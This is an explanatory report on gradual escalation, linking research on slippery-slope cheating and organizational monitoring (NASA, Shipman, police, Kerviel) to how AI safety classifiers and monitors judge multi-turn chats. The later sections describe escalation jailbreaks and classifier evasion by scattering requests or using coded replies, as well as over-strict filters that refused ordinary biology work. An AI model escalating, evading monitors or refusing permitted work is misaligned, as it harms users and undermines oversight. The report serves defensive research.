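The participants in the jar experiments judged estimates that they believed might be somebody else's. Other studies test whether people behave worse themselves when the wrongdoing grows gradually. This is arguably closer to the situation of a chat model, which writes the threatening letter itself, whereas a monitor, like the jar participants, judges what the model wrote.

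*The Slippery Slope* (Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2015) found that gradual steps lead to more cheating. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes one of the experiments, in which 73 students solved math problems over three rounds, marked their own work and paid themselves from an envelope. Hidden codes let the researchers compare what students took with what they had earned. One group could take $0.25 per correct answer in the first round, $1.00 in the second and $2.50 in the third. Another group earned nothing for two rounds and then $2.50, and a third earned $2.50 throughout.

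Students in the gradual group cheated at double the rate of the others. Repetition alone can't explain this, since the group that earned $2.50 throughout had three chances to cheat for the full amount. Still, the size of the difference is uncertain because the 73 students were split into three groups of only about 24 each.

Welsh and colleagues attribute the effect to moral disengagement, in which people persuade themselves that their usual standards don't apply. Someone who has excused taking a quarter finds it easier to excuse taking a dollar. In another of their experiments, prompting people to think about risks and bad outcomes just before they could cheat prevented the cheating. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) reports six experiments in which gradual change made occasional cheating more likely to become continuous.

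The role of excuses is less certain than the cheating itself. Mulder and van Dijk (2020) point out in *Moral Rationalization Contributes More Strongly to Escalation of Unethical Behavior* that Welsh and colleagues measured people's excuses and their cheating without controlling either. People inclined to cheat may also be inclined to make excuses, so the excuses may not have caused the cheating.

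Mulder and van Dijk therefore told people which side to argue. In their first experiment, 373 participants imagined a business dinner where four people split a €40 bill. Half imagined claiming back the €10 they had paid, and half imagined claiming the full €40. All of them then wrote an argument for or against claiming the whole bill, and said how likely they would be to claim it on another trip.

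Arguing in favor raised that likelihood by about 1.1 points on a seven-point scale, but the increase was about the same whether people had imagined an honest or a dishonest first claim. The experiment therefore shows that making excuses encourages dishonesty, but not that it makes earlier dishonesty escalate. From their three experiments together, Mulder and van Dijk conclude that excuses do contribute to escalation, mainly among people whose self-image depends less on being moral.

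Bribery experiments produced the opposite result to the cheating experiments. In four studies, Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues (2017), in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, found that people were more likely to commit severe bribery when they could do it immediately than when they had first committed a minor form of it.

*When a "Golden Opportunity" to Bribe Arises, It's Hard to Pass Up*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes the first study. In it, 86 students played the head of a construction company bidding for public contracts against a computer-controlled rival. Some could invite the official who awarded the contracts on a private vacation, which guaranteed them an advantage in all later rounds. Others could start with a banquet, which gave them an advantage in a quarter of the later rounds, and then offer the vacation. Both routes cost the same overall, but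 students were much more likely to bribe when the vacation was available immediately. The pattern held when players earned real money and when people played all the roles.

The two sets of results can both be right, because the experiments differ in what gradual change requires of a person. In the math experiment, the reward for cheating grew, and a student could cheat in the last round without having cheated before. In the bribery game, the gradual route took two corrupt acts instead of one. Köbis suggests that people may be reluctant to act corruptly repeatedly and would rather get the whole benefit from a single act. The participants also recognized that severe bribery was worse, consistently rating it as less moral than mild bribery.

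A long series of steps gives a person or a chat model more chances to stop. A user who asks for eight small changes to a letter gives the model eight chances to refuse. Splitting a request into steps helps the user only if each step looks much less objectionable than the whole, or if agreeing to one step makes the model more likely to agree to the next.

### Gradual change in perception and judgment

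Research on vision offers sounder evidence that people miss slow changes. In a typical test of slow-change blindness, part of a picture fades or changes color over several seconds, and many viewers don't notice even when looking straight at it. Gino and Bazerman cited work by the psychologist Daniel Simons on this effect and suggested that something similar happens when a person's conduct slowly gets worse.

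But people can miss a gradual change and still judge the result correctly. Someone who doesn't notice a wall turning from red to blue can still say that it is blue. Similarly, a reviewer could miss that a letter got harsher with each draft and still recognize the final draft as a threat. Slow-change blindness would only matter if the reviewer relied on noticing the change to raise an alarm.

Prevalence-induced concept change is more relevant because it affects the judgment itself. David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues described it in 2018 in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. They showed people a long series of colored dots and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, people started calling purple dots blue. In another experiment, people judging research proposals began to reject harmless ones when unethical ones became rare. The shift occurred even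 when the researchers warned people about it and paid them to resist it.

This supports the general idea that people judge a case by comparing it with other recent cases. However, the cause was a change in how common the bad cases were, and it made people stricter. A human reviewer who reads flagged conversations all day might therefore raise more false alarms when harmful conversations become rare. When harmful conversations become common, borderline ones could start to look mild. Neither effect would show that a reviewer's standards slip over the eight turns of one conversation.

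### How far the analogy applies to AI

A per-message classifier fails because a single message, such as the last request in the letter to the neighbour, doesn't contain enough information. It can't have grown used to small steps, since it carries no benchmark from one message to the next. The watchdogs in the jar experiments did have enough information, because every photograph showed the whole jar. A newcomer who had missed the earlier rounds could judge the eleventh estimate as well as anyone.

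Bringing in somebody who hasn't seen the earlier steps helps when a watchdog has grown too lenient, but a classifier that is given too little of the conversation needs those steps. Once a monitor is given the earlier conversation, though, that conversation can also influence its standards. Fixing the classifier's problem could therefore make it too lenient as well, and developers have to test for this separately.

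Chat models can see the earlier conversation, and their replies often get less safe as it grows, but this doesn't show that their benchmark moves. Li and colleagues found that escalation worked better than persistence in conversations of similar length, as we would expect if the benchmark moved. However, we would see the same result if the last request were simply worded more mildly, or if the earlier messages made it seem innocent. Lu and colleagues found that a model's position on the Assistant Axis depends mostly on the latest message. This is some evidence against a slowly moving benchmark, although that axis measures character, not standards of harm.

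A human reviewer could be affected too, particularly one who follows a conversation live and approves each turn. A reviewer who reads the finished letter before the messages that led to it has no accepted steps to compare it with. Reading in this order takes little extra effort, so it may be worth doing even without proof that reviewers need it.

An AI judge is a language model that reads a conversation and rates how harmful it is. If it reads the complete transcript once, it can compare the last turn directly with the first, which may be difficult for a person relying on memory. It seems more likely to overlook gradual escalation if it rates the conversation after every turn and its earlier ratings remain in its context, because a series of "safe" ratings can make another "safe" rating more likely.

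Developers could test this with a better version of the jar experiment. They would give the judge the same final turn after a gradual lead-up and after a sudden change, with the same facts and the same number of turns over the limit in both versions. If the judge rated the final turn as less harmful after the gradual lead-up, its benchmark would probably have moved. Repeating the test without the judge's earlier ratings would show whether those ratings caused the shift.

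## How organizations detect slow changes in employee conduct

Laboratory evidence that people overlook gradual wrongdoing is weak, but organizations still have to deal with conduct that worsens over months or years. Studies of two American disasters describe how this can happen. Hospitals, police departments and banks have methods for detecting it, and their records give some idea of how well these methods work.

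### Accepted anomalies at NASA

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in one of the booster rockets. Engineers had known for years that these seals eroded in flight. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that they came to accept the erosion through a series of decisions that each made sense at the time, a process she calls the normalization of deviance.

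When shuttle engineers found damage, they worked out the cause and fixed it, at one point by adding a heat-resistant putty, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Some later flights came back with less damage or none, so the fix seemed to have worked. At other times the damage exceeded what they had accepted before, but in circumstances so unusual that they didn't expect it to happen again. Eventually erosion became so common that they took it as a sign the shuttle was performing as predicted.

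NASA had a formal review before each launch, with four levels and open debate. However, the reviewers depended on the project engineers for information, so they ratified the earlier decisions. NASA's internal safety staff got their funding from the organization they were checking and couldn't run their own tests. An external safety panel was independent but inspected infrequently. Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way NASA's organization kept overseers from seeing how serious the erosion was, even though nobody hid it.

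In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of accepting that foam broke off and hit the vehicle. The board that investigated found that the two accidents had similar organizational causes.

### Practical drift

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The pilots mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones, even though an air force radar plane was directing the fighters (New World Encyclopedia, *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*). After almost two years, investigators had found no single culprit. In *Friendly Fire*, Lieutenant Colonel Scott Snook attributes the accident partly to practical drift, which he defines as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

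Practical drift doesn't change the written rule, so an auditor can find it by comparing what people do with what the rule requires. At NASA, an auditor would have found the paperwork in order, because reviews had approved each departure. To see the change, the auditor would have had to compare the seals' performance with what was originally expected of them. Gradual escalation is closer to practical drift, since a chat model's refusal policy doesn't change while the conversation moves away from it.

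### Criticism of these accounts

The presidential commission that investigated Challenger put more of the blame on managers. As Vaughan summarizes its report, managers tended not to pass problems up the hierarchy, and NASA took growing risks, apparently "because they got away with it the last time". NASA then brought in new managers and stricter rules but still lost Columbia, which suggests that these failings were not the whole problem.

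This favors Vaughan's account, but it's an imperfect test because NASA never gave its new safety office the direct authority the commission had asked for, and later budget decisions undid some of the other reforms. The Columbia investigation isn't fully independent support for her view either, because she worked on its staff as a researcher and writer.

Leveson, Allen and Storey offer an alternative to Snook's account in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*. They attribute the shootdown to inadequate control over safety at each level of the organization. On this view, an investigator should also ask whether the written procedures were good enough, rather than assume that following them would have prevented the accident.

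Vaughan's and Snook's accounts are both limited because they start from a disaster and work backwards. Every shuttle mission had anomalies on many parts, and NASA flew 24 missions without losing a shuttle before the Challenger disaster. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever engineers accepted an anomaly would have raised one before every flight. To find out whether accepted anomalies predict accidents, researchers would also need to study programs that accepted them and had no accidents. Vaughan herself says the warnings looked much clearer afterwards than at the time. Her account explains how a standard can slip but not which changes a monitor should flag.

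### Death rates: Harold Shipman and Bristol

Harold Shipman was an English family doctor who murdered his patients over more than two decades. A public inquiry identified 215 confirmed and 45 probable victims, most of them older women. Because elderly people often die of natural causes, a single death gave others little reason to suspect him.

*Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) explains how a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, could have helped. Factories developed such methods in the Second World War to monitor armaments production. For a doctor, the method keeps a running total that reflects how far patient deaths exceed the expected number, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

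Plus Magazine's *Could maths have caught Shipman?* shows why it is useful to total the figures over several years. In the early 1990s Shipman had around ten more deaths a year than expected, which put him 1.7 standard deviations above the average. About 4% of ordinary doctors would be at least that far above average in any given year by chance, so one such year proves very little. But if the years are independent, only about one ordinary doctor in 3,000 would average that far above over four years. By 1998 Shipman had nearly 40 excess deaths, or 6.6 standard deviations, and a single year's figures would have been enough to flag him.

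The expected number has to reflect the patients' risk. *What is the best method to monitor surgical performance?* describes a version in which each death adds to a running total and each survival reduces it, by amounts that depend on the patient's risk. If the chart is set to detect a doubling of the odds of death, the death of a patient who had a 2% risk adds 0.67, while the death of one who had a 40% risk adds 0.36. The total never falls below zero, so a surgeon's years of good results don't build up credit that would delay an alarm when results get worse.

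In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) applied a closely related test to old records. It could have raised an alarm about Shipman in 1985 or not until 1997, depending on the data source and whom they compared him with. An alarm at the end of 1985 would have come 13 years before his arrest, when he had already killed about 64 people but roughly 200 of his eventual victims were still alive.

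They also tested the records of babies who had heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary between 1984 and 1995. The alarm could have come after a national register of heart surgery for 1991 was published. They found no significant deviation from expected performance in a team of heart surgeons in London.

These results show what the method could have done with the right data, but nobody could have achieved them at the time. Spiegelhalter and Best point out that death rates for individual family doctors had never been available. The researchers also knew which cases had turned out badly before they ran the test. And one unremarkable team in London is little evidence about how often the method raises false alarms.

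A later study for the Shipman inquiry gives a better idea of how common false alarms are. Researchers at Imperial College London monitored 1,009 family doctors using data from 1993 to 1999. Twelve crossed the alarm threshold, including Shipman. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates. About 1% of the doctors other than Shipman therefore set off a false alarm, even though the researchers had adjusted the threshold for the large number of doctors. At that rate, monitoring all 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales would have flagged about 300 innocent ones. Mortality rates varied more than thirtyfold between doctors even after adjustment for patients' ages, and the data contained very little else about patients' health.

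Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend using the charts for screening, followed by a cautious investigation in several stages. According to evidence submitted to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a more recent public inquiry into events at an English hospital, the charts would have flagged Shipman about 18 months before anyone raised concerns, but they would have shown only that he was an outlier, not that he was a murderer.

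Hospitals have since used the method. According to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, the team at Imperial College that analyzed Bristol's results now runs a system that alerts hospitals to high death rates for particular diagnoses and procedures. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* compared a sequential test with Massachusetts state reports on 23,020 heart bypass admissions. Across 83 yearly hospital records, the test raised six alerts at three hospitals, and the state reports identified five cases at two hospitals. This suggests that an automated test can produce results close to those of a full official review, although five cases are too few to measure its accuracy well.

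### Police early-intervention systems

Many American police departments try to identify officers at risk of misconduct early enough to offer training or support. *Identifying Police Officers at Risk of Adverse Events* (Carton, Mahmud et al., 2016) found that the departments' systems typically relied on simple thresholds that experts had set by intuition.

Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig (2024), in *Predicting Police Misconduct*, tested a statistical alternative on Chicago police records. They trained a model on up to five years of data on complaints against officers and the officers' uses of force, arrests, attendance and assignments. The model predicted which officers would have an on-duty misconduct complaint upheld by investigators in the following two years.

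The model had an AUROC of 0.752, which is the chance that it ranks a random officer who later commits misconduct above a random one who doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.0. Flagging the 5% of officers ranked highest, about 600 people, would have caught 22% of those with later on-duty misconduct. Only 1.9% of all officers had such misconduct, so we calculate that about one in twelve flagged officers did, the same proportion as among the flagged doctors. Between 30% and 40% of flagged officers were involved in some kind of later misconduct, on or off duty.

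Stoddard and colleagues found that many minor events predicted officers' misconduct better than one serious event. They compared officers who had a complaint upheld in the past five years with an equally large group who had the most complaints of any kind. About 3% of the first group later had another complaint upheld, compared with 5% of the second. Their model lost nearly half its predictive ability when they removed complaints that investigators hadn't upheld.

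The companion policy brief, *Understanding and Improving Early Intervention Systems* (Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig, 2024), summarizes this as "focus on patterns, not events". It also acknowledges that this approach can be unfair, because some of the complaints may be unfounded and could still affect an officer's career. That risk is easier to justify when a flag leads to support rather than discipline.

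The same reasoning supports keeping classifier scores that fall below the threshold. A message that scores just under it is a bit like a complaint that investigators didn't uphold, in that several together may be informative even if one isn't. But several such scores may be weaker evidence than several complaints, because complaints often come from different people, while the scores all come from one classifier that may make the same mistake every time.

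Critics worry that police monitoring systems just flag busy officers, who make more arrests and so attract more complaints. Stoddard and colleagues checked this by subtracting the risk expected from each officer's activity and assignment. About 70% of the flagged officers remained flagged. Where the adjusted and unadjusted predictions disagreed, the unadjusted ones were more accurate. Adjusting for caseload was essential for the doctors with patients in care homes but made the police predictions slightly worse, so organizations have to test it in each setting.

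Ranking officers by their number of complaints over two years caught about a quarter fewer of the officers with on-duty misconduct than the full model did. A small department could reasonably accept that loss because this much simpler method requires neither a large dataset nor the money to develop a model.

### A rogue trader and 74 alerts

Banks limit how much their traders can risk, and separate control departments check the trades for errors and anomalies. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, got past these controls for more than two years. He was allowed to take only small risks on whether the market would rise or fall. According to the bank's internal investigation, *Mission Green* (2008), he built up an unauthorized position of about €10 million in July 2005. It grew to about €140 million by August 2006, €5.6 billion by the end of March 2007 and more than €30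 billion that July. He closed his positions by the end of the year, then built a new one of €49 billion in less than three weeks in January 2008. The bank lost €4.9 billion overall.

Kerviel hid the positions by entering fictitious trades that appeared to cancel them out. His manager checked that the desk's net position stayed within its €125 million limit, but the limit was useless because Kerviel could falsify the figures. The manager didn't examine the individual trades, which would have revealed the fraud.

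The control departments noticed anomalies. Investigators later found 74 alerts about Kerviel's trades, of which 39 were directly linked to the fraud and 25 indirectly. (*Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds* gives a total of 93.) Staff mostly followed their procedures, but those procedures treated each alert as a separate problem. Kerviel would give an explanation, sometimes with a forged email, or cancel the trade, and staff closed the case once the anomaly disappeared. He also varied his methods, so he seldom had to deal with the same people twice.

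A running count of alerts for each trader would have brought these cases together. Whether 74 alerts would have stood out depends on how many other traders set off, particularly in a department where trading volumes had doubled in a year. The count could also have included other warning signs. Kerviel reported €25 million in earnings from trading for the bank's own account in 2007, but his authorized trading for that account could explain only about €3 million.

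Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008) describes day by day the last alert, which finally worked. On 7 January 2008 a risk report showed an extremely large exposure from eight trades. An employee asked Kerviel about them the next day and later admitted that she hadn't understood his answer. He cancelled the trades on 9 January, and the risk department considered the problem solved.

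However, the accounting department had received a copy of the data on 8 January, before the cancellation. It used this copy to calculate how much capital the bank needed, and on 15 January the same eight trades turned up again. Kerviel offered several more explanations and eventually named another bank as his trading partner. A colleague then contacted someone he knew at that bank and discovered that the trades were fictitious. The fraud came to light because the accountants had a record that Kerviel couldn't alter and because a colleague checked his story with someone at the other bank.

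### Compulsory leave and job rotation

Many banks require traders to take an unbroken period of leave each year while a colleague looks after their work. The colleague has no stake in the earlier decisions and hasn't grown used to them. Job rotation does something similar by moving people to new positions. Vaughan says in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* that people inside an organization can come to see behavior as normal that outsiders would consider deviant.

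Kerviel was reluctant to take any leave. A senior manager formally raised this with him four times but accepted his explanations, which often referred to his father's death. Leave would probably have made the fraud much harder to sustain, because he had to keep cancelling fictitious trades and entering new ones before anyone checked them.

Comparing an employee with a temporary replacement is also useful because the caseload stays the same. Shipman's CUSUM chart fell after 1998, when a temporary doctor took over his practice. Shipman was already under arrest by then, but a monitor might see a similar fall if a doctor's patients died at an unusual rate except when someone else was in charge.

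Bringing in new people can also weaken supervision. Kerviel's direct manager resigned in January 2007, and the bank didn't replace him until April. In between, Kerviel's position grew to more than €5 billion, and in March he approved the earnings figures for his own main account. The new manager had no trading experience and trusted his staff to answer his questions. A new observer has to know enough about the work to recognize a bad answer. We can see from these cases why compulsory leave could help, but not how often it exposes wrongdoing.

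### Applying these methods to conversations

The medical charts compare a doctor with a fixed reference, whereas NASA kept adjusting its idea of acceptable damage. An AI monitor can use the written refusal policy as its fixed reference, but someone has to interpret the policy's rules. The doctors' reference was a number calculated from the deaths of many similar patients, and there is no comparable expected level of hostility for the eighth message about a noisy neighbour. The choice of reference can matter a great deal, as it did for the date of Shipman's alarm.

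Adding up evidence over time also works better for monitoring employees than chatbot users. A doctor sees patients for years, and the Chicago model used up to five years of records. A chatbot session with eight turns provides only eight observations, and Cisco's testers succeeded within five turns. A company can continue the total across sessions if the user keeps the same account, but many users can reset it by registering with a new email address. Police officers can't clear their complaint records this way. The total also relies on estimates of harm, which are less certain than a count of deaths. If a classifier mistakes a nurse's ordinary vocabulary for something dangerous, it will probably do so in every message, and the total will rise even though the nurse has done nothing wrong.

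That nurse and a crime novelist both need the same kind of adjustment as the doctors with patients in care homes. But a chatbot company often knows only what users say about themselves, which may be false. It would be safer to adjust for things the company can verify, such as whether the messages come through a hospital's software or a homework app. The Chicago results are a reason to test even this adjustment before relying on it.

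A fresh reviewer is easier to arrange for a conversation than for a trading desk, because a company can give the whole transcript to a new copy of the chat model. The reviewer needs the original transcript, since a summary written by the chat model could omit important details. A reviewer who relied on that summary would be in the same position as NASA's launch reviewers, who depended on the project engineers. A new copy may also share the chat model's blind spots, so a different model or a person would be a more independent check.

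Starting a review should require less evidence than punishing someone. Only about one in twelve of the alarms about doctors and police officers was correct, which is acceptable for a confidential check but not for a suspension. For an AI service, even checks would be a lot of work. If 1% of a million harmless sessions a day set off an alarm, the service would have 10,000 false alarms to review daily. It also can't spend months on each one, as a medical investigator might, because the user may have the harmful answer within minutes. Any response during the conversation therefore has to be quick, and mild enough that a company can justify using it on thousands of innocent people.

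## Classifiers that judge one message at a time

A per-message classifier scores each message separately, much as Société Générale's control staff handled the alerts about Kerviel, so it is fast and takes little compute. It works well against some kinds of harm, even when the user escalates gradually.

### From message to decision

Developers usually build a per-message classifier from a small language model modified to produce a score instead of text. The application compares each message's score with a threshold before passing the message to the chat model, and a second classifier can check the reply. The application then discards the scores or logs them without using them in later decisions.

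Most chat applications show a reply while the model is still writing it, so a reply classifier has to score the reply before it is complete. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong, et al., 2025) describes a classifier built at Anthropic that produces a new score after every token. Each score estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the application cuts the reply off as soon as a score exceeds the threshold.

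The software around the classifier has to work too. During Anthropic's tests, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged a reply, which made it seem that one outside tester had defeated the system completely.

### Training on written rules

Sharma and colleagues started with a list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content in ordinary language, which they call a constitution. The one for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and prohibits help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then wrote requests in each category, along with harmless and harmful answers. The researchers translated and paraphrased these for variety, and had a model write simulated attacks, some several turns long. They also added ordinary harmless requests so that the classifier would learn what to let through.

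Each training example has a label *y*, which is 1 if the text is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The classifier produces a probability *p*, and training adjusts the classifier to reduce the loss

−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)],

which is small when *p* is close to the label. Sometimes the same text is harmful in one example and harmless in another. The average loss is then lowest when *p* equals the share of harmful examples. An ideal classifier of this kind therefore gives a message the probability that a message with that wording is harmful.

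### Why small steps score low

Suppose one in 500 requests for a closing sentence like the one in the letter to the neighbour is for a threatening letter. The most accurate score a classifier can give such a request is then 0.002. A larger classifier or more training data can't improve on that, because nothing in the message distinguishes the threat from the other 499 letters. To catch it, the operator would have to set the threshold at 0.002 and block 499 harmless letters for every threat.

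Developers may also deliberately train a classifier to give low scores early on. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes the successors to Anthropic's 2025 system, consider two exchanges with the same harmless opening, only one of which later turns harmful. If every token takes on the label of its whole exchange, training pushes the score for the shared opening toward 0.5, even though there is nothing wrong with it. They avoid this by giving each token *t* a weight in training:

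*wₜ* = exp(*zₜ*) ÷ Σ exp(*zₛ*).

Here *zₜ* is the raw score before its conversion to a probability, averaged over the latest 16 tokens, and the sum covers all the scored tokens *s* in the exchange. If an exchange had only three tokens, with raw scores of −4, −4 and 2, the third would get 99.5% of the weight. The low scores on the first two would add almost nothing to the classifier's loss, even if the exchange was harmful. In a harmless exchange, a single confident false alarm greatly increases the loss.

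The resulting classifier gives low scores until harmful content appears. That suits a filter that decides when to cut off a reply, but it makes the scores a poor early warning of gradual escalation.

### The cost of a lower threshold

Suppose a classifier sets off a false alarm on a fraction *p* of harmless messages, and its errors are independent. The probability of at least one false alarm in a harmless session of *n* messages is

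1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If errors are independent, a classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages would interrupt about 5% of harmless 50-message sessions (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). If a lower threshold raised the false-positive rate to 1% per message, it would interrupt about 40% of them. To keep false alarms to 0.1% of these sessions, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 50,000.

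In practice the errors aren't independent, as with the nurse whose ordinary vocabulary keeps setting off alarms. If each of the 50 messages in a session has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, between 0.1% and 5% of sessions will have at least one, depending on how the alarms cluster. The rate is 0.1% when the false alarms all fall in the same few sessions, and 5% when no session has more than one. Clustering therefore spares most users but concentrates the false alarms on people like the nurse, who may hardly be able to use the service.

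Sharma and colleagues gave priority to stopping attacks in Anthropic's first prototype filter, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. For a later version, they set limits on false alarms first and then looked for the thresholds that stopped the most attacks within those limits. One limit allowed at most half a percentage point of extra refusals on multi-turn requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. An operator with a limit like this can't keep lowering the threshold until the filter catches mild requests.

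### When the reply itself contains the harm

If the last reply in a conversation contains a complete set of prohibited instructions, a reply classifier receives the same text whether the user asked for it bluntly or worked up to it over twenty friendly turns. Ignoring the context is an advantage here, because the earlier conversation may have weakened the chat model's refusals but can't influence a classifier that never sees it.

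Sharma and colleagues measured what each classifier adds, using a random sample of requests from people they had paid to attack the system. With safety training alone, the chat model gave harmful answers to about 14% of the requests. A classifier for prompts reduced this to 2%, and adding one for replies reduced it to 0.5%. The attackers' methods included gradual escalation, but the figures don't show separately how well the classifiers handled it. The 14% rate is low, probably because many attackers had changed their questions so much to get past the filter that the answers were no longer very harmful.

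The advantage disappears when the harm comes from combining several replies, as in the letter to the neighbour, because a reply classifier never receives the document the user assembles from them. The same is true of fragmentation.

An operator can sometimes avoid this problem. If a writing tool stores the document, the classifier could score the whole draft after every change, and the scored text would include the threat by the eighth request at the latest. This wouldn't help if the user assembles the text somewhere else.

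The classifier's rules also have to cover the subject. The classifiers that Sharma and colleagues tested were for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so their rules would not cover a threatening letter even if the classifiers processed all of it.

### How well the 2025 classifiers worked

For the main test of the prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets detailed answers to nearly all prohibited questions in a field. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total on ten questions about weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives, but nine contained answers at that level to more than six. The prototype also refused 44% of ordinary traffic.

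The later version was more practical and covered only chemical weapons. It blocked over 95% of simulated attacks of kinds that hadn't appeared in its training data, compared with 14% for the chat model alone. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was more noticeable for conversations about chemistry. Running the classifiers along with the chat model took 23.7% more compute than running the chat model alone.

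These results are impressive, but they don't measure resistance to gradual escalation. Someone who escalates until the model answers one dangerous question has succeeded, but the main test would count this as a failed attack. The 95% figure comes from automated attacks that combined known tricks to get answers to ten fixed questions.

Anthropic's prompt classifier reads the chat model's entire input, which can include earlier turns, and some of the attacks in its training data ran over several turns, so it isn't a pure per-message classifier either. The reply classifier is closer to one, since it reads only the reply.

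### Reading a reply together with its prompt

In further testing, Cunningham and colleagues found two weaknesses in this arrangement. Attackers could scatter the parts of a harmful request through a longer harmless text, or have the model answer in coded language that looks harmless when read without the prompt. Disguises like these also make the model less useful to the attacker. In two examples, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% in one and 49% in the other.

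The remedy is the exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then scores the reply as it appears, with the prompt still available. A reply full of odd references to cooking reads differently if the prompt has assigned them other meanings. The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the earlier pair because it used a larger model to check the replies.

To save compute, the researchers first run a smaller classifier on every exchange. It passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of the traffic, to the larger classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because they only trigger a second check. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this two-stage design to a 2001 system by Viola and Jones for detecting objects in images, whose fast first layer discarded most of the images that didn't contain the object.

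In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the chat model's activations. The chat model has already computed these numbers to write its reply, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an openly available model, would need about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion. In the final system, the probe sends 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combines the scores from both stages to make its decision.

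The table compares the four systems. In it, "serious weakness" means an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Serious weaknesses found | Attack queries | Cost (first system = 100) | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
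| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in compute. If the first system still added about 24% to the chat model's compute, as it did in 2025, the last one would add less than 1%.

The gain in security is harder to judge because testers found so few weaknesses. At the first system's rate, they would find about four in 226,000 queries, and they would find two or fewer by chance about one time in five. The three newer systems together provide better evidence, with eight weaknesses in 993,000 queries, less than half the first system's rate. But the researchers changed the questions and the payments between tests, so the comparison isn't exact. Experts outside the paid program also found universal jailbreaks for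 the two classifiers run in sequence, though this took considerable effort and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues contrast the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but in their own comparison the older design refused only 0.073% of queries. Most of the apparent improvement therefore has a cause other than the new design, such as a different threshold. The 0.38% was also the increase in refused conversations, while the 0.05% is the share of refused queries. If refusals were independent, a rate of 0.05% per query would mean at least one refusal in about 2.5% of 50-query sessions. Some of those refusals would be correct, so the false-positive rate is probably a little lower.

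The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, which is again a problem for people like the nurse.

An exchange classifier may help against gradual escalation because it judges replies "in their full conversational context", as Cunningham and colleagues describe it. If it receives all the earlier turns, it has every piece of the letter to the neighbour, but it may not use that information. The researchers applied their ordinary prompt classifier to exchanges without any special training. Its training labels cover whether an exchange contains prohibited content, not whether a conversation has been moving toward it, which is what monitors of whole conversations try to judge. Part of the testing used exchanges of at most 20,000 tokens, so that part can't show how the classifiers behave in very long sessions.

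### Filters that developers have deployed

OpenAI adopted a two-stage filter in 2025. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first checks whether the content is about biology, and a second classifier, which uses more compute, examines only the exchanges that are. Checking the topic helps against escalation because a mildly worded last request may not look harmful but will often still be recognizable as a question about biology. The second stage then has the difficult task of judging whether the request is harmful.

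Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with deliberately strict classifiers. When they flag a request, a less capable model answers instead, which the company calls a fallback. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that fallbacks occur in under 5% of sessions on average and acknowledges that some of the flagged requests are harmless. At the 0.05% refusal rate measured in December 2025, a session would need about 100 queries to have a 5% chance of a refusal. People do use Fable 5 for long tasks, which could explain some of the difference, but the new classifiers were probably much stricter as well.

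Biologists noticed the difference most. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first sent almost all biology queries to the weaker model, and that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task. Biology is hard to filter because the same knowledge serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. For example, researchers developing a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against.

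In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to redraw the line between permitted and restricted questions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing. An operator can therefore sometimes remove many false alarms by changing what the classifier looks for, rather than raising the threshold on the same scores.

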